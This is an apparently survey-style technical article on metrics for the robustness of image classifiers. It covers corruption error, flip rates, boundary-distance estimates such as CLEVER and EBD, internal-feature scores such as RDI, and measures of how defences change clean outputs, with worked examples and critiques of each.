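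Suppose corruption raises classifier A's error rate from 10 to 30 percent and classifier B's from 25 to 40 percent. A is the better choice for any mix of clean and corrupted images, because it makes fewer errors on both, even though corruption adds 20 points to its error rate and only 15 to B's. Relative corruption error, which is based on this increase, is more useful for studying how much damage corruption does, but networks with little accuracy to lose can score well on it. For example, a classifier that answers "cat" every time has a relative corruption error of zero, because corruption never changes its answer.

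*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) measures retention, which is performance on altered images divided by performance on clean ones. Under common corruptions, the model ABMIL retained 96% of its clean performance and ZACH-ViT retained 92%. But ABMIL's clean performance was weaker on most of the datasets, and ZACH-ViT had the best average rank on corrupted images.

Hendrycks and Dietterich found that ResNet-50, a much more accurate network than AlexNet, made fewer errors on corrupted images (an mCE of 76.7%) but lost slightly more accuracy to corruption (a relative mCE of 105.0%). They concluded that years of better architectures had barely changed corruption robustness in itself. Other designs did improve it. DenseNet-121 made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%) but had a lower mCE, 73.4%, and a lower relative mCE, 92.8%.

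### Flip probability

For ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and Dietterich count changed labels instead of errors. The flip probability (FP) is a label-change rate over m sequences of n frames each:

FP = (number of frames whose label differs from the previous frame's) / (m(n − 1))

In noise sequences, the prediction for each noisy frame is compared with the prediction for the clean first frame, because the noisy frames do not follow from one another. The flip rate is the classifier's flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate (mFR) is the average over the ten types.

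If a network labels five successive frames "dog", "dog", "wolf", "dog" and "wolf", the label changes in three of the four steps, so the flip probability is 75%. In a noise sequence, each noisy frame's label is compared with that of the clean first frame. Two of the four would differ, so the flip probability would be 50%.

A classifier that is more accurate on ImageNet-C is not always more stable on ImageNet-P. The older VGG-19 had a higher mCE than ResNet-18 (88.9% against 84.7%) but a lower mean flip rate (66.9% against 72.8%).

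### The same names without a baseline

Liu and colleagues kept the names of all three scores but dropped the division by AlexNet's results. Their mCE is a plain average error rate, their relative mCE is that error rate minus the clean one, and their mFR is a plain flip probability. Hendrycks and Dietterich published enough detail to calculate roughly what ResNet-50 would score under both sets of definitions:

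| Score for ResNet-50 | Divided by AlexNet's result | Without the division |
|---|---|---|
| mCE | 76.7% | about 61% |
| Relative mCE | 105.0% | about 37 points |
| mFR | 58.0% | about 8% |

The same network could have an mFR of 58% in one paper and 8% in another, so the gap between these figures does not necessarily reflect a sevenfold difference in stability. The formula that Liu and colleagues print for flips compares neighbouring frames in every sequence, including noise sequences, which can also change the result.

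The plain versions are easier to interpret, since an mCE of 61% means that the network got 61% of the corrupted images wrong. They also don't depend on a network from 2012. However, the hardest corruption types can dominate the average.

### An average is not a worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average over corruptions, ideally weighted by how often each occurs in the real world:

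average over c of Pr[f(c(x)) = y]

Robust accuracy counts an image as correct only if the network labels it correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Suppose each image has 1,000 permitted versions and one fools the network. Accuracy averaged over the versions is 99.9%, but robust accuracy is 0%. The average is the right figure for an operator whose cameras produce those versions at random, but an attacker who can search for the bad version will succeed every time. A good corruption score is therefore no evidence of safety against an attacker.

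A score between the average case and the worst case tolerates a small share of failures. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls this probabilistic robustness and presents it as a compromise between the brittleness of average-case training and the excessive caution of worst-case training. In the example, every image would pass at a tolerance of 1% and fail at 0.01%.

The two tests also cover different changes. Heavy fog can alter pixel values by far more than the usual budget of 8/255, and most perturbations within that budget look nothing like fog or snow. Even perfect robust accuracy would therefore not guarantee good results on ImageNet-C.

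### Does adversarial training help with corruptions?

The evidence is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that networks trained with TRADES resisted attacks well on small images but were vulnerable to corruptions. Lower clean accuracy may explain part of that weakness. On CIFAR-10, their TRADES network classified 75.8% of clean images correctly, compared with 89.4% for the undefended network. Their mean corruption error (mCE) is a plain error rate, so it does not adjust for this 13.6-point gap.

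*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training can greatly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, especially under fog and altered contrast. The pattern was the same on corrupted handwritten digits. Results have been more favourable on CIFAR-10-C, the small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) cites one study in which ℓ∞ adversarial training improved accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, and another in which adversarially trained ImageNet networks did no better than standard ones on ImageNet-C.

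The training budget may explain some of the disagreement. In *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022), networks trained with smaller budgets did better on CIFAR-10-C than those trained with larger ones. A network that is somewhat less robust to large-budget attacks may therefore be more accurate under noise and blur.

A defence that fails against attackers can still make predictions steadier. Other researchers had already broken adversarial logit pairing when Hendrycks and Dietterich tested it, but it cut the flip probability of a ResNet-50 by 41% on a version of ImageNet-P with smaller images. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, concluded that robustness to attacks and robustness to common perturbations are independent. That seems too strong, because adversarial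 training often changes both. But the direction of the change varies enough that neither score can substitute for the other.

### Bench-C: confidence and correctness together

Recent benchmarks extend corruption tests to vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), for example, adds changes that have no natural scale of severity, such as watermarks and borders. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces Bench-C, which also measures how corruption affects the model's confidence in each answer option. The benchmark has 849 multiple-choice questions, and each image comes in 95 corrupted versions (19 types at five severities).

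For each answer, Bench-C calculates a mismatch C between confidence and correctness. If the answer is right, C is one minus the confidence in it; if the answer is wrong, C is the confidence itself. S measures how evenly the model spreads its confidence over the options, from 0 (all on one option) to 1 (equal). With ΔC and ΔS for the changes from the clean to the corrupted image, the Robustness Alignment Score is

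RAS = −ΔC − [ΔC]₊[−ΔS]₊ − [ΔS]₊[−ΔC]₊

where [a]₊ is a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. The second term penalises a model whose mismatch grows while it becomes more decisive. The third reduces the credit for a better match if the model also becomes less decisive.

Suppose a question has two options and the model answers the clean version correctly with confidence 0.9, so C is 0.1. Three possible results after corruption are:

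| Corrupted answer | ΔC | ΔS | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, confidence 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| Wrong, confidence 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Wrong, confidence 0.95 | 0.85 | −0.18 | −1.01 |

Accuracy would treat the first result as no change and the other two as equally bad.

Sui and colleagues tested 13 models and sorted the pairs of clean and corrupted answers into four groups:

| Clean answer | Corrupted answer | Share of pairs | Mean RAS |
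|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 39.9% | −0.019 |
| Right | Wrong | 12.0% | −0.709 |
| Wrong | Right | 4.8% | +0.462 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 43.2% | −0.021 |

A model can keep the right answer while losing confidence in it. This happened in the first group, but mean confidence in the answer fell by only 1.9 percentage points. The second group is more worrying. Its mean ΔC was 0.679, which requires an average confidence of about 0.84 across the clean and corrupted answers, so the models were often confident in the errors that corruption caused.

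RAS has the same weakness as relative corruption error. All 13 models had negative averages, so a model that ignored the image and never changed its output would score zero and rank above all of them. Qwen2.5-VL had the worst RAS and mPLUG-Owl3 the best, but under corruption Qwen2.5-VL answered about 55% of questions correctly and mPLUG-Owl3 about 42%.

Sui and colleagues describe Bench-C as a tool for diagnosing failures, not for estimating how common they are. They started with 4,000 questions and favoured those on which three small models changed their answers as the corruption grew, so the shares in the table don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use.

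### Corruptions that networks have already seen

A corruption score is evidence of how a classifier handles unfamiliar conditions only if the corruptions are new to it. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C no longer meets this condition, because networks now train on enormous collections of web images that already include plenty of blur, noise and JPEG artefacts. High scores on ImageNet-C could therefore reflect exposure to the same corruptions during training.

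A proposed replacement for ImageNet-C uses six artificial distortions that rarely occur online, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. Across 58 networks, scores varied much more than on ImageNet-C, where they had levelled off. The best networks still matched or beat the best of 19 human participants.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned one large network on images with exactly these distortions, to check that the task was solvable:

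| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Accuracy on vertical lines rose by 42 points, even though accuracy on undistorted images fell slightly. Familiarity with a distortion can therefore matter far more than small differences between networks, and a network that scores well on the tested types may still do poorly on others. Improving accuracy on one type can even reduce it on the rest. When Hendrycks and Dietterich added a denoising step to ResNet-50, its mCE rose from 76.7% to 82.1%, probably because the step also removed fine detail from images without noise.

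### Do synthetic corruptions predict real failures?

Testing on simulated snow is useful only if networks that perform well on it also perform well on real snow. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They used semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a street scene with a category such as road, car or person. They compared networks' scores on the 15 synthetic corruptions, at the middle severity, with the same networks' scores on photographs taken at night and in real rain, snow and fog.

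| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation across networks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 types | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that average performance under synthetic corruptions is a reliable proxy for performance in real conditions, though not for every condition. Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to which real condition it best predicts. Some of the overall correlation may come from general ability, since a network that segments clear scenes well tends to do better in any weather, real or simulated.

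Other researchers avoid the problem by producing the changes with a real camera. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, a collection of photographs taken under different lighting and sensor settings, because nobody knew whether robustness to synthetic changes would carry over to real ones. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) added a second collection of 192,000 images, taken under a wider range of lighting. Wei and colleagues used photographs from both collections in their recapture experiment.

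Even a perfect correlation between synthetic and real error rates would only show that the synthetic test ranks networks correctly. If every network made twice as many errors in real fog as in simulated fog, the correlation would be 1, but the synthetic error rate would be half the real one.

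## Distance to the decision boundary and measures from inside the network

An attack with a budget fixes the largest permitted change and records whether the label survives it. An evaluator can also ask the reverse, how large a change it takes to alter the label. The boundary distance of an image x is the size of the smallest perturbation that does so:

d(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest logit. An input's distance to it depends on the norm, as an attack budget does. This distance differs from the true class's logit lead over its closest rival, which Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) call the logit margin in *Does simple trump complex?*. An image with a logit margin of 3 is far from the boundary if the logits change slowly as the image changes, and close to it if they change quickly.

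### From distances to a robustness curve

If a classifier labels an image correctly, an attacker with budget ε can cause an error exactly when the boundary distance is at most ε (counting a tie as an error). Among initially correct images, the share with d(x) ≤ ε is therefore the share that can be made to fail at ε. Images that the classifier gets wrong from the start are errors at every budget, so

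RA(ε) = (number of correctly classified images with d(x) > ε) / n

Plotting this for every ε gives a robustness curve. Suppose two models each classify five images correctly. Model A has boundary distances of 2, 9, 9, 10 and 10, and model B has 5, 5, 6, 7 and 7.

| Budget ε | Robust accuracy of A | Robust accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 80% | 100% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 8 | 80% | 0% |
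| 10 | 0% | 0% |

B is better at a budget of 4, and A is better at a budget of 8. A also has the higher mean distance (8 versus 6), but B is still the better choice for someone who expects attacks of size 4.

The mean distance equals the area under the curve. A's curve stays at 100% up to 2, at 80% from 2 to 9 and at 40% from 9 to 10, so the area is 2 + 5.6 + 0.4 = 8. The mean therefore weights all budgets equally, including ones so large that the altered image may really belong to another class. An evaluator who cares only about budgets up to 4 can cap every distance at 4 before averaging. A then scores 3.6 and B scores 4.

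*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) found that in real networks, too, an image's distance to the closest point on the boundary can vary greatly within one dataset. The mean alone can therefore hide a large group of fragile images.

### Estimates from above and below

Finding the exact distance is NP-complete, as Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometrical Approach to Evaluate the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, point out, so evaluators calculate bounds. Any successful adversarial example shows that the boundary is no farther away than that example. A certificate, like those behind certified accuracy, proves that it is no closer than some radius:

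certified radius ≤ d(x) ≤ size of the smallest adversarial example found

PGD's adversarial examples may lie far beyond the nearest boundary, so evaluators use minimum-norm attacks such as DeepFool and FAB, which look for the smallest change. FAB starts from an estimate that treats the network as linear around the image:

d(x) ≈ (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖_q

Here z_y is the logit of the true class, z_j is the logit of a rival, and the gradients are with respect to the image. The denominator uses the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation, which is ℓ2 for an ℓ2 distance and ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ distance. Suppose an image has only two numbers, the true class leads by 0.7, and the difference in gradients is (0.6, −0.8). The difference has an ℓ2 norm of 1, so the ℓ2 distance is about 0.7. Its ℓ1 norm is 1.4, so the ℓ∞ distance is about 0.5. Changing each number by 0.5 in its harmful direction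 reduces the lead by 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.

The formula is exact for a linear classifier. For a neural network, FAB moves to the estimated boundary, recalculates the gradients there and repeats. The result still overestimates the distance if the attack misses a closer part of the boundary.

*Not So Robust After All* (2023) used DeepFool to estimate the distance to the decision boundary for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. For the network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, the mean estimated distance was smaller than the budget used in training. DeepFool can only overestimate the distance, so the true mean is no larger. This result is plausible because a network with 44% robust accuracy at some budget, like the 2018 entry on RobustBench, has more than half of its images within that budget of an error.

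Brooks and colleagues tested what happens when training tries to increase an estimated distance directly. They trained VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Distance used in training | Clean accuracy | Under APGD, cross-entropy loss | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step linear estimate, heavy penalty on small distances | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
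| FAB | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

The first network looked the most robust under APGD but had almost no robustness under AutoAttack. The one-step method treats the denominator of the estimate as a constant during training, so training can increase the estimate just by enlarging the logit lead. That may have made the cross-entropy gradients useless to APGD, as multiplying the logits by 200 did.

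Using FAB to measure the distance more accurately did not solve the problem. DyART also uses FAB, with a smoothed version of the boundary, but it calculates more accurately how the distance changes as the network's weights change. Brooks and colleagues suspect this explains its advantage.

### CLEVER: an estimate of a lower bound

Certificates are hard to compute for large networks. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a score called CLEVER that estimates a lower bound instead of proving one. It starts from a real guarantee. Let g be the lead of the predicted class over class j, and let L be the largest norm that the gradient of this lead reaches anywhere within a radius R of the image. The lead can then shrink by at most L for each unit of distance, so class j cannot overtake within a distance of

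min(g / L, R)

The difficulty is finding L, because nobody can check every point within the radius. CLEVER samples points at random and extrapolates:

1. Draw 1,024 random points within the radius and calculate the gradient norm at each.
2. Keep the largest of the 1,024 norms.
3. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to them. This is a distribution for maxima that has a finite upper end.
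5. Use that upper end as the estimate of L.

For an untargeted score, the evaluator repeats the calculation for every other class and keeps the smallest result. Each class requires 512,000 gradients per image.

If the lead is 3 and the estimate of L is 2, CLEVER gives a distance of 1.5. But if the samples missed a small region where the gradient norm is 6, the guarantee extends only to 0.5. Underestimating L, the steepest slope, makes CLEVER overstate the guaranteed distance.

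An attack exposes some of these errors when it finds an adversarial example closer than the supposed lower bound. Weng and colleagues counted such cases on 100 ImageNet images per network, using the Carlini–Wagner attack and ℓ2 distances. Depending on the target class, the score was too high for 0% to 4% of images on MobileNet and ResNet-50, and for 15% to 25% on Inception-v3. They add that the excess on Inception-v3 was fairly small. The true error rates may be higher, since a score below the attack's distance can still exceed the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

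When Weng and colleagues applied defensive distillation, which retrains a network on another network's softened confidences, the mean ℓ2 CLEVER score of a small CIFAR-10 network rose from 0.072 to 0.130. They concluded that the defence had made the network more resilient. In *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness*, Yu, Qin and colleagues (2019) found that a distilled CIFAR-10 network had 72.3% accuracy under PGD but 0.0% under a Carlini–Wagner attack, both with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

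Both findings can be right, because a defence can move the boundary away from the images and still leave most of them close enough to it to be attacked within the budget. In the experiments by Weng and colleagues, distillation also raised the mean ℓ∞ distance of the closest attack from 0.018 to 0.024, which is still less than the budget of 8/255, or about 0.031.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that CLEVER estimates a bound without guaranteeing one. His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary network to round every pixel value up to the nearest step. With 255 steps, the images look practically the same and the network is about as fragile as before. But the staircase is flat between jumps, so random samples almost never land on a slope. CLEVER's estimate of L is then zero, and the network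 gets the highest possible score.

The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions with jumps, but Goodfellow showed that replacing the jumps with very steep ramps satisfies the theory and still makes CLEVER's sample-based estimate misleading. He also warned that computer rounding can unintentionally produce flat regions, and CLEVER does not indicate when this happens.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that the score is for designers who know how their own network processes an image, and who can ignore the staircase when calculating gradients because its output is close to its input. The researchers tried this on a 121-layer DenseNet with 100 ImageNet images. For the easiest target class, the mean score fell from 0.142 without any defence to 0.102 when the network first reduced colours to three bits per channel, and to 0.115 when it first applied JPEG compression,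 so neither step produced a false improvement.

The reply deals with masking that the evaluator knows about. Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might work in that case, and he was concerned about masking that nobody has noticed. The reply also doesn't turn the estimate into a guarantee. It adds a version of CLEVER that accounts for curvature, but the mean scores were close to the original ones, at roughly a tenth to a quarter of the distance that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed. The scores don't show whether this gap arose because the attack missed closer examples or because the lower bound is very conservative.

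Wang and colleagues consider CLEVER too slow and often wrong. Unlike CLEVER, their alternative, the Adversarial Converging Time Score, depends on the attack used. It divides the gap between two classes by the speed at which the attack closes it, so a gap of 3 that shrinks by 1.5 per unit of perturbation gives a time of 2. A different attack may find a shorter route than the one the score describes.

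### Why random directions miss a close boundary

*Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (2019) introduced a simpler estimate, Empirical Boundary Distance (EBD), which Liu and colleagues adopted. The evaluator picks a set of random directions at right angles to each other, moves the image along each one until the label changes, and keeps the shortest distance. EBD is the average of these shortest distances over the images:

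EBD = (1/n) Σᵢ minᵥ φᵥ(xᵢ)

Here φᵥ(xᵢ) is the distance along direction v, measured as the root mean square of the changes to the image's pixel values. A higher EBD is supposed to mean a more robust network.

The search needs no gradients, so gradient masking does not affect it. Its weakness is that random directions are usually far from the shortest route to the boundary. If the boundary is flat and lies at an ℓ2 distance d, a route at an angle θ to the shortest one reaches it after a distance of d / cos θ. In an image with 3,072 numbers, a random direction is almost at right angles to the shortest route, and cos θ typically has a magnitude of about 1/√3072, or 1/55. Half of all random routes therefore lead away from the boundary, and those that lead towards it are typically about 55 times too long.

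Trying more directions helps only a little. The best of 1,000 would still typically give a distance about 17 times too long, or about 120 times too long for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 numbers. An attack that follows the gradient doesn't have this problem, because the gradient points along the shortest route to a flat boundary.

Measurements on trained models are consistent with this. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) measured the ℓ2 distance to the boundary in three kinds of direction for models that classify handwritten digits. The boundary was closest in the direction of an adversarial example, farther away in the direction of the nearest image from another class, and farthest in random directions.

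EBD can therefore make a fragile network look robust. These are results from Liu and colleagues for ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD | EBD | EBD-2 (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 0.0% | 35.2 | 2.2 |
| PGD adversarial training | 74.2% | 5.5% | 18.1 | 3.9 |
| TRADES | 40.6% | 4.4% | 26.1 | 19.9 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 56.2% | 0.4% | 45.2 | 3.0 |

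PGD fools the undefended network on every image, yet that network has almost twice the EBD of the one trained on PGD examples. None of the four networks resists PGD well, so the table is little guide to the EBD of a robust ImageNet network. It does show that a network can have a high EBD without being robust at all. On CIFAR-10, however, the undefended network has the lowest EBD, at 3.5, compared with 9.0 to 10.0 for four defended ones.

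Clean accuracy may affect these averages too. Under the printed definition, the search stops once the label is wrong, so a misclassified image has distance zero. If Liu and colleagues included such images, about 59% of the distances in TRADES's average of 26.1 are zeros, and its average over correctly classified images would be about 64. Reporting distances only for correctly classified images, alongside clean accuracy, would avoid the ambiguity.

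EBD-2 replaces the random search with an iterative attack and counts the steps needed to change the label. One such attack is BIM, which repeats FGSM with a small step size. With steps of 0.0005, the undefended ImageNet network failed after an average of 2.2 steps, a change of at most about 0.0011 in any input value. On CIFAR-10, the average was 8.6 steps for the undefended network and 61.0 for one trained with AWP, a form of adversarial training that also perturbs the network's weights. Those 61 steps change any input value by at most 0.0305, close to the ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 in the same study.

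The number of steps times the step size is an upper bound on the ℓ∞ distance, because the path may double back. Masked gradients can make EBD-2 too high. A step count can't be interpreted without the step size, since halving the step size would roughly double the count.

Liu and colleagues recommend EBD for measuring robustness to random noise, where random directions are appropriate. But they also cite EBD when they argue that TRADES is weaker than its accuracy under attack suggests. A short distance in a random direction would reveal a weakness, but a long one is little evidence of robustness against an attacker who can choose the direction.

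### How steeply the loss changes

Other structural scores measure how strongly a perturbation affects the network, whether or not the label changes. The 2019 paper that introduced EBD also introduced empirical noise insensitivity. The evaluator makes M altered copies of each of N images, using attacks, noise or blur, and compares the loss on each copy with the loss on the original:

I(ε) = (1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ |loss(xᵢ) − loss(μᵢⱼ)| / ‖xᵢ − μᵢⱼ‖∞

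Here μᵢⱼ is the j-th altered copy of image i, which differs from the original by at most ε in ℓ∞. If the loss rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the largest change to any pixel value is 0.03, that copy contributes 0.6 / 0.03 = 20. Despite the name, a lower value means a less sensitive network.

Computing the score requires true labels and the confidence in the true class, but no access to the network's internals. The score is based on the Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope anywhere, but it is an average slope over the chosen copies. Adding many mildly noisy copies to a few adversarial ones will therefore usually lower the score. Because the score uses an absolute value, it also counts a blur that corrects an error as instability.

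Rescaling the logits changes the score in a less obvious way. Suppose there are two classes and the true one leads by 3 on the clean image. One perturbation reduces the lead to 1, and another reverses it to −1. Both change the image by 0.03:

| Logits | Contribution if the lead falls to 1 | Contribution if the lead falls to −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Halved | 9.1 | 25.8 |
| Unchanged | 8.8 | 42.2 |
| Doubled | 4.1 | 70.8 |

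Doubling the logits makes the network look more stable under the first perturbation and less stable under the second, although it changes no labels in either column. The overall score can rise or fall, depending on how many of the copies cause errors.

Yu and colleagues showed the problem on trained CIFAR-10 networks with a related score, sharpness, which measures how much the loss can rise near an image. An undefended network had a sharpness of 22.7, and an adversarially trained one had 0.43. Dividing the weights and biases of the undefended network's last layer by 100 left its predictions unchanged but reduced its sharpness to 0.095, which made it appear flatter than the adversarially trained one.

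Their own robustness score is the inverse of the largest divergence, within the budget, between the output probabilities for the clean and perturbed images. To make the score independent of the logits' scale, they replaced softmax with a function that divides all logits by the largest absolute logit, adds 1 to each, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With softmax, multiplying the last layer by 100 changed the undefended network's score from 0.96 to 0.012, and dividing it by 100 changed the score to 1,678. With the replacement, the score stayed between 57.9 and 59.5.

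The normalised score also suggested that defensive distillation added little robustness. The distilled CIFAR-10 network scored 60.5, close to the undefended network's 58.3 and far below the 182.6 of an adversarially trained one, even though the distilled network had the highest PGD accuracy of the three. But the score relies on gradient ascent to find the largest divergence, so a failed search would again make the network look too robust. The replacement for softmax is also sensitive to shifts in the logits. Adding 10 to every logit leaves softmax confidences unchanged but makes the normalised probabilities nearly equal, which raises the robustness score.

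### What the hidden neurons do

Two further scores in the framework by Liu and colleagues require access to hidden neurons. Neuron sensitivity compares a neuron's output on each clean image with its output on the adversarial version:

σ = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖a(xᵢ) − a(x′ᵢ)‖₁ / dim(a)

Here a(x) is the neuron's output. In many image networks, a "neuron" applies the same filter across the whole picture and outputs a grid of numbers, so the formula divides by their count, dim(a). If a grid has four numbers and they change by 0.1, 0.3, 0 and 0.2, the sensitivity for that image is 0.15. A robust network should have low values, because its neurons' outputs for a picture of a dog should hardly change when an attacker alters a few shades in the picture.

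Neuron uncertainty is the variance of a neuron's output, averaged over images, and measuring it requires no adversarial examples. The printed formula takes the variance separately for each image. This makes sense when the neuron outputs a grid of numbers, but the variance of a single number is zero unless the network has some randomness and the evaluator runs it several times. Even for a grid, a high value is not clear evidence of fragility, because it may only reflect a picture with detail in one corner.

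Neuron sensitivity and neuron uncertainty both depend on an arbitrary choice of scale inside the network. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If all the weights and biases that feed a layer of these neurons are multiplied by 10, and the weights that lead out of it are divided by 10, the network's outputs and boundary distances stay the same. But the layer's neuron sensitivity rises tenfold and its neuron uncertainty a hundredfold.

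Rescaling the logits does not change the hidden neurons' activations, although it may change which adversarial images a gradient attack finds. Comparing the raw sensitivity of two networks is risky because their neurons may have different scales. Dividing each neuron's change by its typical variation on clean images would remove this difference, but a large change in a neuron that has no effect on later layers would still count as much as an equally large change in one that decides the label.

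### The Robustness Difference Index

A recent score avoids attacks altogether. Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, propose the Robustness Difference Index, which measures how well a network separates its classes internally. For each test image, the evaluator takes a feature vector with one number per class from near the end of the network, and groups the vectors by predicted label. Four quantities follow:

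- the centre of each class, which is the mean of its vectors;
- IntraD, the average distance from a vector to the centre of its own class, averaged over classes;
- the overall centre, which is the mean of the class centres;
- InterD, the average distance from a class centre to the overall centre.

The index is

RDI = (InterD − IntraD) / max(InterD, IntraD)

The index lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value is supposed to mean greater robustness. For example, if each vector is a single number, with one class at 1 and 3 and the other at 7 and 9, the class centres are 2 and 8 and the overall centre is 5. IntraD is then 1, InterD is 3, and the index is 2/3. Multiplying every feature by 10 doesn't change the index, because the factor cancels out.

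The calculation needs neither true labels nor perturbed images. Song and colleagues use predicted labels because they want to describe the boundary the network has learned, and they accept that the score makes sense only for a reasonably accurate network.

RDI revises an earlier score, ROBY, which also compares distances within and between classes. ROBY normalises its distances separately for each network, which makes scores from different networks hard to compare. It also examines every pair of classes, and on a dataset with 200 classes it took 220 seconds, compared with 8.8 seconds for RDI. Averaged over six networks and five image datasets, RDI took 4.4 seconds and an evaluation with PGD took 133 seconds.

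Song and colleagues tested RDI on those five image datasets and one dataset of spoken commands, with five to seven networks on each. Within every dataset, networks with a higher RDI had higher average accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, for example, MobileNetV2 had an RDI of 0.39 and an accuracy of 8.9%, while AlexNet had 0.49 and 25.2%. Adversarial training raised RDI in almost all cases.

The CIFAR-10 attacks were weak, however. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.1, more than three times the usual 8/255, yet these ordinary networks kept 9% to 25% of their accuracy. RobustBench lists 0.0% for standard training even at the smaller budget. PGD took ten steps of 0.0025, so it could move at most 0.025 from its starting point, a quarter of the budget. Square Attack beat PGD on all six networks with only 200 queries, which also suggests that PGD was failing. The experiment therefore shows that RDI tracks resistance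 to these particular attacks. True robust accuracy at that budget was probably close to zero for every network, which would leave no differences for RDI to predict.

Clean accuracy is another possible explanation. On CIFAR-100, the six networks rank in the same order by clean accuracy, RDI and accuracy under attack, so RDI may partly measure how well a network has learned the task. That explanation fails on CIFAR-10, where AlexNet had the lowest clean accuracy and the highest RDI.

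A more basic limit is that RDI measures distances between features, while an attacker changes pixels. Suppose an image's features are 3 units from the boundary. If the features can move by at most 1 unit for each unit of change in the image, the attacker has to change the image by at least 3 units. If they can move by up to 100 units for each unit of change, a change of 0.03 may be enough. Two networks can produce identical features on every clean test image, and so have the same RDI, while differing this much in how far their features move for a given change in the image.

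## What a defence changes on clean inputs

A defence also changes a network's outputs on clean images. Five scores, which Liu and colleagues took from DEEPSEC, compare those outputs with and without the defence.

### Counting corrected and sacrificed answers

Classification accuracy variance (CAV) is the change in clean accuracy. The rectify ratio (CRR) is the share of images that the undefended network gets wrong and the defended one gets right. The sacrifice ratio (CSR) is the share that the undefended network gets right and the defended one gets wrong. Images that both networks get right, or both get wrong, cancel out, so

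CAV = accuracy with the defence − accuracy without it = CRR − CSR

Suppose a defence corrects the network's answers on 12% of images and makes its answers wrong on another 12%. CAV is then zero, although 24% of the answers have switched between right and wrong. If most of the new errors are on images of pedestrians, the network may be more dangerous in a car even though its accuracy is unchanged. CRR and CSR correspond to the corrections and harmful flips in the earlier paired test, but here a defence causes the changes instead of a perturbation.

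### Changes in confidence

Two further scores cover only the m images that both networks classify correctly. Classification confidence variance (CCV) is the average change in true-class confidence, where p is the undefended network's confidence and pᵈ the defended one's:

CCV = (1/m) Σᵢ |p(yᵢ | xᵢ) − pᵈ(yᵢ | xᵢ)|

In both CAV and CCV, "variance" means a difference, not the statistical measure of spread. CCV ignores the direction of the change, so a rise in confidence counts the same as a fall.

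Classification output stability (COS) compares the confidences in all the classes. It averages the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between the two networks' output distributions, P and Q:

JSD = ½ Σⱼ Pⱼ log(Pⱼ / Mⱼ) + ½ Σⱼ Qⱼ log(Qⱼ / Mⱼ), where M = (P + Q)/2

The divergence is 0 for identical outputs and at most log 2, or 0.69 with natural logarithms. A higher COS therefore means less stability, despite the name. If the undefended network gives a photograph of a cat confidences of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and the defended one gives 0.6 and 0.4, the photograph adds 0.30 to the sum for CCV and 0.063 to the sum for COS. COS can also detect changes that CCV misses. If the confidences for "cat", "dog" and "fox" go from 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to 0.6, 0 and 0.4, the photograph adds nothing to the sum for CCV but 0.28 to the sum for COS.

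The 2021 preprint by Liu and colleagues gives these results, in percent, for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. NAT is an older form of adversarial training, and Rand randomly resizes and pads each image before the network classifies it.

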